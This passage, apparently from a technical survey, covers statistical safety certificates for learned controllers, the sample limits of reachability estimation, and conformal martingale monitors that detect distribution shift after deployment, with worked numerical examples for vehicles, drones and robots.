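The filter with the largest correction had the most violations. A large correction makes the car switch to the backup policy early, in states where that policy had little training. As in the barrier-function example, a wider margin made the system less safe, and only phase 2 can detect this.

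The theorem for phase 2 states that the safety probability follows a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution, where k is the number of violations in N runs. This cannot be literally true, since a frozen policy's safety probability is a fixed number. But the certificate is sound if the engineer reads the distribution's 5% quantile as a 95% lower confidence limit, because that quantile is the standard exact limit for a proportion. The limit reaches 99.9% after 2,995 runs with no violations, but it is only 88% for the ensemble, which had two violations in 50 runs.

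The certificate from phase 2 meets every need except the last one. It covers whole trajectories of the deployed policy, it applies to the data in hand, and with enough clean runs it can bound the failure probability as low as desired. It uses no world model or prediction set. However, the engineer has to run a possibly unsafe controller thousands of times, which is easy in a simulator. The result holds only for initial states from the same distribution and, in this case, only when the other vehicles never change speed.

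### From probability to geometric accuracy

Some verification methods require the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from a given set of initial states. A low failure probability is not enough for these methods. An estimate built from sampled trajectories can contain 99.9% of the probability and still miss a thin branch of the reachable set that leads into an obstacle.

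Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, determine when a small missed probability also means a small geometric error. They measure the error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Three conditions are enough to ensure that the estimate misses no distant branch:

- The set of initial states has no thin spikes or cusps.
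- The sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in that set.
- The dynamics are Lipschitz with constant L, so nearby trajectories separate by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T.

Under these conditions, every ball of radius r around a reachable state has a probability of at least

ρ × (r/(2R e^(LT)))ⁿ,

where n is now the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. The formula holds for r up to a limit set by the shape of the initial set. If the estimate misses less probability than this, it must contain a point in every such ball, so no reachable state is farther than r from it. A full Hausdorff guarantee also requires that the estimate does not extend too far beyond the true set.

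Because of the exponent n, the conversion gives a tight accuracy only when the missed probability is very small. For a drone with six state variables that starts uniformly in a ball, with LT = 1, missing at most 0.1% of the probability guarantees an accuracy of only 1.7R. An accuracy of 0.1R requires missing less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth with n is unavoidable for independent samples. For the hardest systems in their class, any estimator needs at least 7 million trajectories with six state variables, and 46 trillion with twelve, to reach an accuracy of 0.1R with 95% confidence.

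Individual systems can be easier, but the trend also appeared in a simulated robot arm, where halving the error took about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing the initial states adversarially reduced these factors to about 7 and 23. The theory covers noise-free systems under a fixed controller, so random disturbances would add to the difficulty.

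### Statistical certificates or worst-case proofs

Ma and colleagues consider perfect safety impractical when the dynamics are unknown, and aim for a high probability of safety instead. Classical verification usually assumes known or deterministic dynamics, and it often scales poorly to neural-network controllers. If disturbances are Gaussian, any next state is possible, so a proof that covers every outcome must assume bounded disturbances. Such a proof also depends on a model, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) points out that existing formal certificates hold for a model fixed at design time and can become invalid when the real environment behaves differently.

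One argument for worst-case bounds is that averages can hide rare failures. Liu and colleagues warn that missing an improbable but spatially significant region can make a safety certificate wrong, and they regard geometric accuracy as arguably necessary for safety-critical systems. A failure rate of 0.001 is also specific to one distribution of situations. For example, a delivery robot might fail only when someone steps out from behind a van at a particular distance. If this happens in one of 2,000 calibration episodes, the certificate is correct, but a prankster who discovers the weakness can still trigger the failure every time.

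The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anything selects the dangerous situations. For a frozen policy in surroundings that do not exploit its weaknesses, the failure rate is what the engineer wants to know, and about 3,000 runs without a failure are convincing evidence that it is low. If an opponent can exploit those weaknesses, the rate is a poor guide to safety. Further training can have a similar effect even without an opponent, because a policy that optimises reward inside a world model may learn to reach states where the model overestimates the reward.

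Conformal reachability combines the two approaches. It checks every state inside a tube, as a worst-case proof would, and uses statistics only to support the claim that the real trajectory stays inside. This is useful if the environment model is the least reliable part, but it does not protect against an opponent who can push the system out of the tube.

### Monitoring the assumptions after deployment

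Any certificate can become invalid when a gearbox wears out or the surroundings change. A conformal test martingale can be used to monitor for such changes by testing whether the scores are still exchangeable. Each new score gets a p-value, which is the fraction of all scores so far that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on them. The martingale is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and makes these bets, and a large value is evidence of a change. If there is no change, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching c units by 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

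*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, small p-values, which indicate unusually large errors, are profitable. Each bet can gain at most 50%, so multiplying the money by 100 takes at least 12 observations, however drastic the change.

An ordinary martingale also raises alarms about harmless shifts. On medical spending data, it raised an alarm after a shift in the inputs that increased coverage. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by computing the p-values with estimated likelihood-ratio weights. They therefore test the joint hypothesis that the mechanism is unchanged and the weights are accurate. They also compute a second martingale from the inputs alone. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting. If only the weighted one does, the mechanism has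 probably changed.

On three tabular datasets with a changed mechanism, the weighted martingale took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm. A method that tracked the miss rate directly took between 537 and 803. For a robot whose exchangeable units are 20-second episodes, a delay of 116 to 190 observations is 39 to 63 minutes.

A long period before the change can slow detection further, because the gambler keeps losing money on bets during it. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that the delay of standard methods can grow in proportion to the time T before the change. They start a new gambler at every step and combine the results, which reduces the delay to about ln(T)/KL for large T, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. If wear makes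 Gaussian errors 20% larger after 10,000 observations, the delay is about 240 observations. No method can achieve a shorter delay asymptotically in their setting, which assumes independent observations.

Using single steps instead of episodes would be faster, but successive errors are correlated, and the martingale reacts to correlation as well as to change. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested such a monitor on five real forecasting streams. The monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic data, but in all 135 runs on clean data from the real streams, so its alarms on those streams could not be used to detect change.

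Other monitors test a claim that remains meaningful under dependence. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) checks a model's predicted transition probabilities directly, without assuming exchangeability or stationarity. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) bets on whether each prediction set contains the outcome. The test is valid for correlated data if every set has the stated coverage conditional on the past. Split conformal prediction does not guarantee this, so an alarm may only mean that the misses cluster, for example on ice, which is still useful for a planner to know.

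Suppose such a monitor checks 90% sets, bets optimally and sounds an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 units. If wear makes the errors 20% larger, the alarm comes after about 200 steps, or four seconds at 50 steps a second. If the errors double on ice, it comes after about 14 steps, including about six misses. Rare failures are much harder to monitor directly. Detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 per episode would take about 12,000 episodes, including about 24 failures.

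*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored condition a required response and a deadline, because detection is useless once a safe intervention is no longer possible. Monitoring prediction errors can meet such a deadline for a slowly wearing gearbox, where the engineer has hours to recalibrate, but it may be too late on ice, where the first error may be the collision itself.
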